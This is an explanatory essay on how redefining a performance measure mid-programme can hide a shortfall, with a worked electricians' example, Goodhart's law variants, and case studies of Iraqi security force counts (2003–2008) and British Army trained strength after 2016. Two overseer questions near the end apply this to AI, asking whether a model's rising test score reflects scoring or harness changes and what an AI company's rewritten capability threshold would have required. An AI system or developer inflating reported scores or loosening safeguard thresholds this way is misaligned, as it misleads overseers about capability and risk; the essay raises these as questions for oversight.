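# Redefining performance measures during a programme, and how to tell when a new definition hides a shortfall

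## What a performance measure consists of and how its definition can change

A performance measure is a rule that turns facts about a programme into a reported number or grade. Governments, companies and charities use measures to tell their funders or supervisors how the work is going, for example by reporting how many soldiers an army has ready or what share of pupils can read. A measure usually comes with a target, which is a value the programme has promised to reach.

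When a reported value rises, the programme may have improved, or someone may have changed how the value is calculated. Both can happen in the same year, and a single headline figure does not separate them. For example, the published totals for Iraqi security forces after 2003 changed partly because of recruitment and training and partly because of decisions about whom to count.

A redefinition is a change to the written rule of a measure while the programme is running. It can hide a capability shortfall, the gap between what a programme was meant to be able to do and what it can do. It can also correct a misleading measure, and sometimes it does both. An overseer (an auditor, legislator, board member or evaluator) has to work out which has happened, and examining each part of the measure separately helps.

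### The parts of a measure

In an invented programme, a government pays for a one-year course for electricians and promises that 60% of the people who enrol will qualify. Of the 1,000 people who enrol, 200 leave early and 800 sit a practical exam, which outside examiners mark out of 100. Of those 800, 400 score 70 or more, 160 score between 60 and 69, and 240 score less than 60. Officials use the exam board's register to count everyone with 70 or more, call those people "qualified", and divide their number by the number who enrolled. The reported figure is 40%, 20 percentage points short of the target.

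That rule has seven parts, and officials can change any one of them while leaving the other six alone.

| Part changed | Old version | New version | Reported figure | Against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40% | 20 points short |
| Thing counted | Passing the exam | Finishing the course | 80% | Met |
| Population | Everyone who enrolled | Everyone who sat the exam | 50% | 10 points short |
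| Threshold | 70 | 60 | 56% | 4 points short |
| Label | Scores of 60–69 are a "near pass" | Scores of 60–69 are "qualified, basic level" | 40%, or 56% if the reader adds the two "qualified" grades | 20 or 4 points short |
| Data source | Exam board's register | Training centres' returns, which list 450 passes because some centres include mock exams | 45% | 15 points short |
| Scorer | Outside examiners | The course's own instructors, who give 480 people 70 or more | 48% | 12 points short |
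| Target | 60% | 40% | 40% | Met |

The same thousand people have the same skills in every row, and in two rows the underlying count is also unchanged. Relabelling, which means giving a level a new name, changes how readers interpret that count. Lowering the target removes the shortfall from the report.

When officials change two parts together, the combined effect is not simply the sum of the separate effects. Dividing by exam-takers alone adds 10 points to the pass rate, and lowering the threshold alone adds 16. Together they add 30, bringing the rate to 70% (560 out of 800), because the extra passes are also divided by the smaller denominator. So an overseer who hears that each of several changes was minor still needs the combined result.

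Careful agencies record each part of a measure in writing. USAID (2018), then the United States' foreign-aid agency, had a standard sheet for each indicator that covered its precise definition, unit, data source, collection method, baseline, targets and any changes to the indicator. Later guidance from USAID (2021) required staff to define vague words such as "effective" and "quality". For a ratio, USAID wanted definitions of both the numerator and the denominator. Staff also had to set targets before they reported any data, according to USAID's *Selecting Performance Indicators* (2021), which rules out the case in the last row of the table, at least on paper.

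The most useful test of such a sheet, from FANTA's training slides *Performance Indicator Reference Sheets* (2017), is whether anyone can use it to derive the indicator's value. If the electricians' sheet contained only "share of trainees qualified", two honest people with the same exam records could arrive at 40% and 70% without breaking any rule.

### Splitting a reported change in two

Once the old and the new rules are both on paper, simple arithmetic separates their effects:

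**reported change = change under the old definition + effect of the new definition**

The last term is the difference between the new figure and the old-definition figure for the same period. Suppose that in its second year the programme moves the threshold to 60 and divides by the number of exam-takers. Again 1,000 people enrol and 800 sit the exam. This time 380 of them score 70 or more, and 560 score 60 or more.

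| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 40% | 38% |
| New definition | 70% | 70% |

The government's published figure rose 30 points, from 40% in the first year to 70% in the second. Under the old definition it fell 2 points, to 38%, so the new definition accounts for 32 points (−2 + 32 = 30). Announcing a 30-point rise would be arithmetically correct, even though fewer people reached the original standard that year.

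All four cells are useful because the bottom row alone would hide a decline. Twenty people fell from the upper band to the middle one between the two years, but the bottom row is flat because the new threshold does not distinguish between those bands. A defender of the programme could therefore cite that row and correctly say that nothing changed under the new rule.

Dual reporting means publishing results under both definitions side by side, which gives an overseer these numbers directly. Without it, somebody has to rebuild the missing cells from raw data, which may no longer exist. If the exam board had recorded only a pass or a fail at 60 in the second year, nobody could recover the 38%. This creates a break in series, a date after which figures cannot be compared with earlier ones. The new definition may have changed the results, but nobody can tell by how much.

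The identity shows how much of the reported progress depends on accepting 60 as the right standard. It does not show which definition is better, and 60 may have been the right standard all along.

### Redefinition, metric drift and gaming

A figure can also stop reflecting actual performance even when the written rule doesn't change. Metric drift is a gradual change in how people apply a measure. The examiners in the invented programme might begin to overlook a late finish, then to round 68 up to 70, until work that scores 70 in the fifth year would have scored 65 in the first. Gaming is a change in behaviour that raises the measured value without improving what it is meant to measure. Training centres might work out that the exam board reuses twelve wiring tasks and drill trainees in little else.

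The identity does not reveal either one. With no new definition, its last term is zero, so all of the apparent progress is counted as "change under the old definition" and looks real. An overseer who has established that nobody rewrote the rule has therefore ruled out only redefinition.

Audits in Texas give some idea of how often agencies depart from a measure's written definition. In one round of checks on state agencies' measures, the Texas State Auditor's Office found 54% reliable and 23% inaccurate, and could not certify the remaining 23%. It listed failure to follow measure definitions among the main causes of inaccurate data, along with missing source documents, calculation errors and a lack of supervisory review. According to the notes to *An Audit Report on Selected Performance Measures at the Texas Facilities Commission* (2025), auditors can also withhold certification when an agency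 has departed from the definition and they cannot determine the true result. These findings are evidence of misapplication rather than drift, because most of the agencies in the earlier round were facing their first such audit and some may have misread their definitions from the start.

Drift and gaming can look identical in the figures because they differ in motive, which crime rates and similar figures don't show. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) described an American crackdown on crime whose main effect was to corrupt the crime statistics. Police under-recorded offences and moved others into less serious categories, although the written categories stayed the same. This counts as gaming because the officers did it to improve the numbers, but it would count as drift if they had slid into it out of habit.

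### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known account of why measures become unreliable, in a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography credits the paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, which says that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Central banks had chosen whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily and begun to guide policy by it, and that relationship then broke down.

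Goodhart's law began as a throwaway line based on limited observation, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog repost of what appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry.

Campbell's version is broader because it covers damage to the work as well as to the number. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to corrupt the process it was supposed to monitor. His example of damage to the work is the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which improved the rate, and the sociologist whose study Campbell relied on believed that many of these confessions were false. Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal".

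The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), wrote the sentence that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) points out that this restatement followed earlier work by Keith Hoskin. It is much broader than Goodhart's remark, and too strong as a universal claim. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, and that the harmful form is more likely when very large discrepancies are not too rare.

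Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart:

- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: the relationship held over the ordinary range and fails at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.
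- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link. A builder chooses a site with a wind-speed model, and then the windmills slow the wind.
- *Adversarial*: other people respond with aims of their own. In the (possibly legendary) case from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional one has little to do with the original law. The scheme is still useful to an overseer, because only the adversarial variant requires a second party with different aims. The other three can make a figure diverge from the facts even when everyone involved acts in good faith, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable with any inexact measure. A gap between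 the figure and the facts is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anybody cheated.

### How gaming leads to redefinition

Suppose the training centres have drilled trainees on the exam's twelve tasks, and the pass rate has risen from 40% to 55% with no improvement in anyone's ability to wire a house. Officials correctly announce that the exam no longer distinguishes good electricians from bad ones. They could bring in unseen tasks, in which case the pass rate should fall back towards 40%, or they could drop the exam and report course completion, which is at 80%. Their statement supports either decision. But repairing an inflated measure ordinarily lowers the figure, so officials who cite gaming and then publish a higher number need to give a fuller explanation.

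An overseer also cannot assume that the body above the programme wants the lower number. According to the encyclopedia entry, financial regulators that have set a target often have an incentive to show success, and may hold back when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result.

A replacement measure adopted in good faith can also become unreliable once people are judged by it. Campbell recounts that early in the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and too large to believe. Officials replaced them with the body count, which covered only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. They accepted an undercount to get a figure that others could check, which was a defensible redefinition. Commanders then began to judge units by the body count, which gave units a reason to produce bodies, and Campbell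 connects that pressure with the massacre at My Lai.

He found the same pattern in studies of Soviet industry. The value, weight and number of goods produced had each been a useful summary of a factory's output before it became the official goal. A nail factory made its largest nails when its goal was set by weight, and its smallest when the goal was set by number.

### Legitimate reasons for changing a measure

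Changing a measure is ordinary administration. USAID's sheet had a space for it, and the Texas State Auditor's Office's *Guide to Performance Measure Management* (2012) covers how and when agencies may do it. In the electricians' programme any of the following would be a respectable reason:

- Gaming or drift has worn out the exam.
- The old rule was vague or contained a mistake. Nobody had settled, for instance, whether a trainee who moves to another centre counts once or twice.
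- Follow-up of working electricians has found that people who scored 65 do the job as safely as people who scored 75, so the threshold was in the wrong place.
- Nearly everyone now passes, and the result no longer separates strong centres from weak ones.
- The job has changed, and an electrician who cannot install solar panels is no longer much use to employers.
- The exam board has closed its register, or a more reliable source has become available.
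- Other regions use a different definition, and the government wants to compare results.

A change of definition can have a sound reason and still hide a shortfall. Good evidence for a threshold of 60 does not explain why the share of people reaching 70 fell, and if the programme stops publishing that share, few outsiders will know that it fell.

### Questions for an overseer

1. What did the programme count at each date, and did the same word cover the same people throughout?
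2. What would the latest figure be under the old definition, and what would the earlier figures be under the new one?
3. Did anyone move a threshold, rename a level or leave units out of the assessment?
4. What reason did officials give for the change, and how close was the programme to missing its target when they gave it?
5. If the written definition stayed the same, does an outside yardstick agree with the reported figure? (An outside yardstick is a second measure of the same capability that the programme does not control.)
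6. When an AI model's test score rises, how much of the rise comes from the scoring rule or from the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts?
7. When an AI company rewrites a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards, what would the old wording have required of it?
8. Who has the authority to change the measure, and what must they publish when they do?

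## Tracing what was counted: Iraqi security forces, 2003 to 2008

An overseer's first step is to record what the reported total included at each date. Iraq's security forces are a good example because American officials published figures weekly, and auditors and outside researchers examined them critically at the time.

In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body then governing Iraq, dissolved the old army and started to build new forces. The coalition planned to hand security over to them, first in single localities and eventually across the country, and to withdraw its own troops as it did so. The number of Iraqi forces counted therefore affected how soon American soldiers could leave.

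### Five labels in seventeen months

In *Iraq's Forces*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace dated March 2005, Miller (2005) tracked the label used for the total in the weekly progress reports. The forces were "operating" from October 2003 to February 2004, "on duty and in training" until June, "on hand" from July to September, "trained/on hand" from October 2004 to January 2005, and "trained and equipped" in February 2005. The labels cover different groups. "On duty and in training" includes a recruit on his first day, and "on hand" can include a policeman who has had no training.

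The categories that made up the total also changed. The Civil Defense Corps became the National Guard. From July 2004 the police and army figures each included two new units. For a while the reports divided forces into untrained, partially trained and fully qualified, and then the "fully qualified" category disappeared. In early February 2005 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and his deputy gave the number of fully trained and equipped battalions as 48 and 74 within the same four hours, a difference of about 20,000 people.

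The table lists the totals with their labels. The earlier rows combine Miller's dates with figures from *Rebuilding Iraq* (Christoff, 2005), testimony by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The 2007 row comes from *Stabilizing Iraq* (Christoff, 2007), and the last row comes from a count that GAO published in June 2008.

| Date | Published total | Label | Who was in it |
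|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | about 203,000 | "On duty and in training" | Soldiers, civil defence troops, police with and without training, 78,000 building guards |
| September 2004, before the change | 165,000 | "On hand" | Trained and untrained forces, apparently without the guards |
| September 2004, after the change | under 100,000 | "On hand", then "trained/on hand" | Trained forces only |
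| February 2005 | 141,761 | "Operational" (Defence Ministry), "trained and equipped" (Interior Ministry) | Absent police included, absent soldiers excluded |
| February 2007 | about 327,000 | The same two labels | As in 2005 (some 144,000 building guards left out) |
| April 2008 | 444,502 | "Trained" | Everyone trained to date, including people who had since died, deserted or left |

The figures in the second column fall by half in 2004 and then more than quadruple, but only some of that reflects a real change in the size of the force. The fourth column changes at almost every step, and most of those changes are breaks in series.

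### The 203,000 of March 2004

In March 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told CNN that the United States was "up to over 200,000 Iraqis that have been trained and equipped". The weekly reports of that period did not use that label, and the figure was close to a count of everyone on the rolls, regardless of training, equipment or attendance. According to Christoff, it included about 76,000 police, 78,000 facilities guards and 38,000 civil defence troops. The guards protected ministries and municipal buildings from theft and vandalism. Miller reported that they had less than a week of training and that 60,000 of the police had none; only 2,300 qualified as fully trained.

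In February 2004 the coalition, citing the growing capability of the Iraqi security forces, tried to shift responsibility to them quickly, and failed. In April insurgents stepped up their attacks, and many Iraqi units around the country collapsed. Some units fought alongside the coalition, but others abandoned their posts, and a few helped the insurgents.

The coalition named training and equipment among the causes. Its commanders had been free to run their own versions of the police course, and some defence forces had not been adequately prepared to face well-armed insurgents. A headcount shows neither problem. Even a count of trained men would not necessarily have given warning, because it would not have measured willingness to fight, which was also missing from all five labels. A battalion of the regular army also proved unwilling to fight Iraqi insurgents in Fallujah that spring, and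 the army's chief of staff created a separate counter-insurgency force in response.

### The fall of September 2004

In September 2004 the Pentagon stopped reporting untrained forces, and the total fell by 40% within a single two-week reporting period, from 165,000 to fewer than 100,000. The State and Defense Departments also stopped counting facilities guards that month, but Miller's chart of the totals excludes them throughout, so the fall he describes seems to have come only from no longer counting untrained forces.

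At almost the same time, the number of forces required rose from 190,000 to more than 270,000. The shortfall grew from 25,000 to over 170,000. The stricter count accounts for about 65,000 of that increase and the higher requirement for about 80,000, so the shortfall could have grown this much without any Iraqi policeman or soldier becoming less capable.

The stated reason for the higher requirement was an American review that summer, which concluded that the forces needed more people to meet the insurgency. The coalition's commander raised the planned police service from 90,000 to 135,000 and the border force from 16,000 to 32,000. The stricter count came after General Paul Eaton, who had run the training effort, said publicly in July that it had gone almost a year without progress. Both changes made the programme look worse, so it is hard to argue that officials redefined the figures only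 to make it look better.

The stricter count also made an improvement look like a decline to anyone who compared only the published totals, which fell by 30%, from about 203,000 in March 2004 to 141,761 in February 2005. Without the 78,000 guards and the 60,000 untrained police, the March figure included at most 65,000 people who could have had any relevant training. On that rough basis, the trained force more than doubled in eleven months.

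Miller was more pessimistic, writing that there had been no progress over the past year and that the number of trained police had barely changed for fourteen months. This is hard to reconcile with his other figures, which imply that about 15,000 police had some training in March 2004 and give 51,000 a year later. His criticism of the training itself is stronger. Two-thirds of those 51,000 had taken a three-week course, while the United Nations norm for police was at least twelve weeks.

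### "Trained and equipped" in February 2005

The figure that GAO examined in early 2005 combined two different kinds of count. The Defence Ministry had 59,695 "operational" troops out of 95,691 required, and the Interior Ministry had 82,072 "trained and equipped" officers out of 175,350. The total was 141,761 out of 271,041, or 52%.

The Defence Ministry left soldiers who were absent without leave out of its count, while the Interior Ministry kept absent police in. US Defense Department officials thought these absentees probably numbered in the tens of thousands, but nobody could subtract them because the Interior Ministry did not get consistent reports from its police stations. A senior American embassy official said that the coalition did not know how many police were on duty at any given time. If, for illustration, 20,000 of the police were absent, the combined total would drop to 121,761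 and the share of the requirement would drop from 52% to 45%.

As late as September 2004, the State Department published how many weapons, vehicles, radios and sets of body armour each force needed and how many it had received. By March 2005, when Christoff testified, neither department released these figures. The label therefore began to include "equipped" a few months after the public lost the data needed to check it.

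There may have been a good reason to withhold the equipment tables, since a list of Iraqi units without body armour would have interested the insurgents. Even so, overseers lost a way to check the total. In the summer of 2004 the published total was too generous, but readers could use the equipment tables to discount it. In February 2005 the total was stricter, but readers could not check what its label claimed about equipment. An overseer who tracked only the total would record the more honest count and miss the loss of equipment data. The dated list therefore needs one column for each figure and another for the supporting tables published with it.

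### From headcount to usable force

The labels counted people at different stages, from being listed on a roll to serving in a unit that could do the job. The rates in this table are invented, and each is a share of the people in the row above.

| Stage | Invented rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| On the rolls (headcount) | – | 100,000 |
| Trained | 70% | 70,000 |
| Trained and equipped | 80% | 56,000 |
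| Trained, equipped and present for duty | 65% | 36,400 |
| All of these, in a unit able to operate without foreign help | 30% | 10,920 |

Most of these rates would sound tolerable on their own, but multiplied together they leave about 11% of the headcount. An official who reported 100,000 and a critic who reported 11,000 on the same day could both be telling the truth.

The count at one stage can also change without the others changing. If the ministry in this example signs up 30,000 recruits but has not yet trained them, the headcount rises by 30% and every other row stays the same. Stopping hiring and spending a year training the men it already has would improve the force without changing the headcount.

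The rates must be conditional, meaning that each applies only to the people who passed the stage before. Suppose that, of 100,000 people on the rolls, 70% have had training and 56% have equipment. Multiplying the two rates gives 39,200 people with both. But if the army issued equipment only to trained men, the true number is 56,000. It is often unclear which group a published percentage is based on, and the result can change this much depending on the group.

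Nobody outside the coalition could have traced every stage of the chain for Iraq, but there is some evidence on individual stages. On presence, Christoff reported in 2007 that about 44,000 of the army's 133,000 soldiers were on leave at any one time. Most were taking their pay home to their families. In some units ordered to fight away from their home areas, more than half were absent without leave.

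The coalition's most direct objection also concerned the number present for duty. *Interim Analysis of Iraqi Security Force Information* (2008), a report by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), repeated an earlier Defense Department estimate that between half and two-thirds of assigned soldiers were present. The American command in charge of training replied that the share had risen to 70% across the army as of 5 April 2008. It added that a single day's count was of little use, and could even mislead, when the aim was to measure growth towards a force of 600,000 to 646,000 by 2010. That is a fair defence if the question is whether recruitment is on course, but anyone deciding how many American troops could leave that summer needed to know how many Iraqis were turning up for duty.

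For the last stage, GAO reported in June 2008 that fewer than 10% of Iraqi army battalions were at the highest of four readiness levels. Multiplying these rates together would be a mistake because they describe different forces at different dates.

From 2005 onwards, coalition advisers and Iraqi commanders also collected information on the later stages, grading units every month on personnel, equipment, training, supply and leadership. These assessments were classified. GAO spent months asking for the ones on individual units, but by March 2007 the Defense Department had only given it aggregate results and let it look at the assessments of two battalions. Congress was then considering a request for another $5.8 billion for the Iraqi forces, and the public figure of 327,000 came from one of the early stages.

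However, the army's basic training had lengthened from eight weeks in 2005 to thirteen, so "trained" meant more in 2007 than it had two years earlier. Comparing the later figure with the 142,000 of March 2005 therefore understates progress in this respect and overstates it in others.

### The dead and deserters who still counted as trained

By April 2008 the label had been shortened to "trained", and the total stood at 444,502. That figure counted everyone trained to date, including those who had since died and the approximately 24,500 soldiers the army had struck off its rolls in 2007 for desertion or absence.

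A cumulative count almost never falls. An army that trains 10,000 men a year and loses 10,000 would report 10,000 more trained men each year without growing. The Iraqi police figure did fall once, from 174,025 in the December 2007 report to 155,248 in the next, because someone found that graduates of basic training had been counted twice.

SIGIR published two counts side by side, as of January 2008, and they show how far "trained" had drifted from the people in service.

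| Force | Assigned (on the payroll) | Trained | Trained as a share of assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 275,300 | 155,248 | 56% |
| National police | 32,389 | 41,399 | 128% |
| Army | 159,938 | 174,940 | 109% |
| All forces | 531,616 | 425,345 | 80% |

The army had more people trained than assigned because its trained count included people who had left. In the police, recruitment had outpaced the training schools. Because the trained were not all still in the force, the totals in the bottom row do not mean that four out of five of its members had been trained.

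The payroll was also a poor guide to strength, because men killed or badly wounded stayed on the rolls so that their families would receive money and medical care. This was humane, and sensible in a country without a working pension office, but it inflated the count. In the Los Angeles Times' *Data on Iraqi forces are called unreliable* (2008), the inspector general's spokeswoman explained that if three of ten people listed as ready are injured or dead, only seven are ready. Fraud inflated the count further. A former head of the training command testified in 2007 that the Interior Ministry was paying 60,000 to 74,000 more people than the coalition had trained, and that about a fifth of the surplus were "ghosts", people who did not exist.

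SIGIR's October 2008 follow-up, *Challenges in Obtaining Reliable and Useful Data on Iraqi Security Forces Continue*, traced the "assigned" figures mainly to ministry payrolls and the "trained" figures to coalition training teams. The ministries and the training teams kept their lists for different purposes. By August 2008, the Defence Ministry's forces had 249,854 people counted as trained and 206,124 counted as assigned. Unless there was more double counting, at least 43,700 of the people counted as trained were no longer on the ministry's payroll.

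SIGIR concluded that the changes in metrics and definitions made it difficult to analyze trends meaningfully. In June 2008, GAO described an increase from about 142,000 in March 2005 to about 445,000 in its main text, but disclosed only in footnotes that the two figures were different kinds of count.

The training command agreed with SIGIR that the total number of trained personnel was not a useful indicator of capability. It pointed instead to the graded assessments of units, but the most quoted word in those assessments was already in dispute.

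### The 2007 dispute over "independent"

Coalition advisers graded Iraqi units from level 1, the best, to level 4. Their guidance at first defined a level 1 unit as "fully capable of planning, executing, and sustaining independent operations". In the spring of 2006 the American corps headquarters in Iraq deleted "fully" and "independent", and the definition became a unit capable of planning, executing and sustaining counterinsurgency operations. When GAO asked why, Defense Department officials could not give a reason.

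The Department continued to tell Congress that some units were "independent" or "fully independent". In May 2007, Congress passed a law with eighteen benchmarks for the Iraqi government. One was an increase in the number of units able to operate independently, although advisers had by then been unable to award that grade for a year.

GAO's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2007) found it "confusing and misleading" to call any Iraqi unit "independent", though it accepted that some units fought better than others. A battalion depends on its ministry for supplies, orders and intelligence, and neither Iraqi ministry could provide them without the coalition. In September 2006 a fuel shortage shut the army's logistics school, which sent 450 soldiers back to their divisions untrained. The military intelligence school had 24 of its 81 authorised instructors. GAO also pointed out that the Department's own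 reports listed units as independent but acknowledged elsewhere that forces in the field often went without support unless the coalition supplied it.

The Department partly agreed. It conceded that the word could cause confusion, but said it kept using the term because it was "more illustrative" than the grade's official name. Its letter gave the full definition of level 1, under which a unit "does not require any compensation for deficiencies by Coalition forces", except in extreme situations. The Department also maintained that only the wording had changed in 2006, not the metrics. But GAO compared two versions of the grading form from that year and found that the number of supply categories had gone from three to five, and that the criteria for leadership, communications, administration and training had also changed.

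The Long War Journal, a website that followed Iraqi units closely, thought that GAO had applied the wrong test. It wrote that a unit is independent in the military sense if it can do its assigned missions with no more than the normal support of its parent command, so a company may rely on its battalion and a battalion on its brigade. By GAO's standard, it argued, no American formation would qualify either, since all of them rely on outside contractors at some level. It added that the Department called only three of the army's 44 brigades, and none of its divisions, independent. The Department's quarterly tables had obscured this by grouping independent units with units that still needed help.

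The website also gave reasons for the missing supply units. The coalition had chosen to field combat troops first. Congress had approved the money to train and equip 33,000 more support troops only in May 2007, and delivery of their trucks could not begin until late December. Sharp (2007), in *Oversight, Sectarianism Mar Iraqi Security Forces Development*, sided with GAO and read its report as a criticism of over-optimistic reporting.

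The definitions give different results for a hypothetical battalion that plans and fights its own operations and draws fuel in the usual way from its division, which gets it from an American depot. The battalion is independent under the Long War Journal's definition, because it relies only on its parent command, but not under GAO's, because the fuel stops when the Americans leave. The Department's written definition seems to support GAO's answer, although an adviser who looked only at the battalion might well grade it level 1.

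The Long War Journal's definition suits a commander deciding which battalion can lead an operation next week. GAO's is better for Congress, which wanted to know whether the coalition could leave. The objection about contractors has some force, since a test that every army fails can't distinguish between them. But the American army pays its own contractors, whereas the Iraqi army relied on a foreign force that hoped to withdraw. There would have been much less disagreement if the Department had printed its definition beside the number. The word "independent" caused trouble again in Afghanistan, in the rating "independent with advisors".

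GAO later closed both of its recommendations as implemented. The first asked the Department to clarify how it used the word "independent", and the record cites the removal of that word from the level 1 definition. But the removal came about eighteen months before the recommendation and had caused the mismatch between the reports and the grading form.

By then, attention had moved to units "in the lead", meaning units that led operations with or without coalition support. The coalition's commander reported in April 2008 that the number of these battalions had risen from 93 in January 2007 to 112 in March 2008. But GAO noted that the later figure included some level 3 units, which advisers had graded as only partially capable, while the earlier figure did not. The increase of 19 therefore cannot be read as improvement until the level 3 units are excluded.

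## Recomputing the result under both definitions: British Army trained strength

Outsiders could not recalculate the 2007 and 2008 Iraqi battalion counts under a single definition, because the Americans kept the grades of individual units secret. Britain's Ministry of Defence made this check much easier when it changed its definition of a trained soldier in 2016. It published counts of full-time soldiers under both the old and new definitions for the same dates, so anyone with its monthly tables can work out how much of the reported rise came from the change.

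British recruits train in two phases. Phase 1 covers basic military skills, and Phase 2 is trade training, which prepares them for a particular type of unit. The ministry used to count soldiers as trained once they had completed both phases. From 1 October 2016 it counted them as trained after Phase 1.

### The ministry's reasons

In June 2016 the Defence Secretary, Michael Fallon (2016), told Parliament that the Army planned to use Phase 1 soldiers in UK emergencies, for example to help during floods or fill in for colleagues responding to a terrorist attack. He expected this to make 3,000 to 5,000 more regulars and about 1,800 more reservists available. Recruits would now take the Army's annual military tests during Phase 1 to qualify for this work, and training schools might send out groups of them under their instructors. The Navy and Air Force kept the old rule because their recruits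 need Phase 2 before they can do their service's core work.

The ministry said that requests for such help had doubled since 2013, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *SDSR 2015 and the Army* (2017), and the Army took part in more than 105 tasks of this kind in 2016. The new count is therefore a reasonable measure of how many soldiers could do work such as filling sandbags, but the old count is closer to the number who could fight.

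That November, Earl Howe, a defence minister, gave the House of Lords another justification, calling the change "simply a reversion to previous methods", which had also counted Phase 1 soldiers (Hansard, *Strategic Defence and Security Review*, 2016). He did not say when the ministry had used those methods. The Ministry of Defence's *Tri-service glossary of terms and abbreviations* mentions only the two-phase rule for the years before October 2016. An older precedent would do little to justify the change, because the Army's target of 82,000 dates from a 2012 plan that, as the House of Commons Defence Committee pointed out, assumed trained soldiers had completed both phases.

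### Above or below target on 1 December 2016

The Ministry of Defence's *UK Armed Forces Monthly Service Personnel Statistics* for 1 December 2016 contains both counts. The differences from target in this table are simple subtractions.

| Full-time strength, 1 December 2016 | New rule | Old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 83,360 | 79,030 |
| Against the Army's 2020 target of 82,000 | 1,360 over | 2,970 short |
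| All three services | 143,680 | 139,350 |
| Against their 2020 target of 144,200 | 520 short | 4,850 short |

Changing the rule turns the Army's shortfall into a surplus and removes almost nine-tenths of the three services' combined shortfall. The ministry continued to compare the old count with its "liability", the number of people it needed at the time, and reported that the Army was 4.4% short instead of claiming a surplus. It also put 139,350, the lower total for the three services, on the first page.

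Changing which groups are counted can also reverse the answer. In the Lords debate, Lord Touhig, a Labour peer, complained that the Army had gone from 76,000 trained people in September to 80,780 by November. His figures appear to cover regulars only. The full-time count, which was 83,770 on 1 October, also includes Gurkhas (soldiers whom the Army recruits in Nepal) and some reservists in regular posts. Under the new rule, the Army is therefore above 82,000 with those groups and below it without them. An overseer who recomputes a figure has to count the same groups under both definitions, or the result will mix the effect of the new definition with the effect of counting different people.

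### The year's change among regulars

| Army regulars | 1 December 2015 | 1 December 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in training or trained | 85,560 | 84,150 | −1,410 |
| Trained, old rule | 77,630 (90.7%) | 76,210 (90.6%) | −1,420 |
| Trained, new rule | Not available | 80,370 (95.5%) | – |

The ministry printed 77,630 and 80,370 in the same row, labelled "of which trained". Someone who read across that row would see a rise of 2,740 in a year. The method from the electricians' programme splits it into two parts:

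2,740 = −1,420 (change under the old rule) + 4,160 (effect of the new rule)

The same calculation works for the trained share, which appears to rise by 4.8 percentage points. It fell by 0.1 points under the old rule, and the new rule added 4.9. The number of trained soldiers fell that year at about the same rate as the Army's total strength.

The ministry marked the break in series in a note under the table and told readers to compare the 2015 figure with 76,210 instead.

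The new rule also changed the number of regulars who did not yet count as trained, a figure that attracted less attention. It fell from 7,930 in December 2015 to about 3,780 a year later, but under the old rule it would have been 7,940. The apparent halving of the training backlog therefore came from the new definition. Moving a threshold shifts people from one category to another, so it changes any measure that uses either category.

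### Overlap, back-casting and splicing

The split needs only the old count at both dates and the new count at the later one. The new-rule count for December 2015 is missing, which matters to someone who accepts the new definition and wants to know whether the Army was improving by that standard. Statisticians have three common ways to deal with such a gap.

An *overlap period* is when an organisation counts under both the old and new rules. One date is enough to measure the new rule's effect on that date, but several are needed to tell whether the effect is stable, and for the Army it was not. The October and November figures under the old rule in this table come from subtracting the Navy and Air Force figures from the three-service total, so rounding may have changed them slightly.

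| Full-time Army strength, 2016 | 1 October | 1 November | 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | 83,770 | 83,620 | 83,360 |
| Old rule | 79,060 | 79,000 | 79,030 |
| Gap | 4,710 | 4,620 | 4,330 |

Over two months the new count fell by 410 and the old one by 30. The gap between the counts consists of soldiers between the two phases, and their number depends on when recruits join and when courses finish. The gap was still changing a decade later, rising from 4,110 in July 2025 to 4,780 that October, according to figures in the Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026). Between those dates the new count rose by 330 and the old one fell by 340, so either side of an argument about whether the Army was growing could have quoted an official figure. Reporting both counts for at least a year would reveal seasonal swings like this.

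*Back-casting* means applying the new rule to the old records. It gives the best answer when the records are detailed enough, but the ministry said it could not separate Phase 1 from Phase 2 soldiers in its records from before October 2016. It therefore published no new-rule figures for earlier dates.

*Splicing* joins two series by using the overlap to adjust one of them. The simplest version adds the gap. In December 2016 the gap among regulars was 4,160, so the estimate for December 2015 is 77,630 + 4,160 = 81,790. Another version uses the ratio of the two counts:

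77,630 × (80,370 ÷ 76,210) ≈ 81,870

Adding the gap makes sense if the training schools always hold about the same number of people, while using the ratio is better if that number grows and shrinks with the Army. The two estimates differ by only 80 here because the Army's size changed little in a year, but they could differ much more over twenty years.

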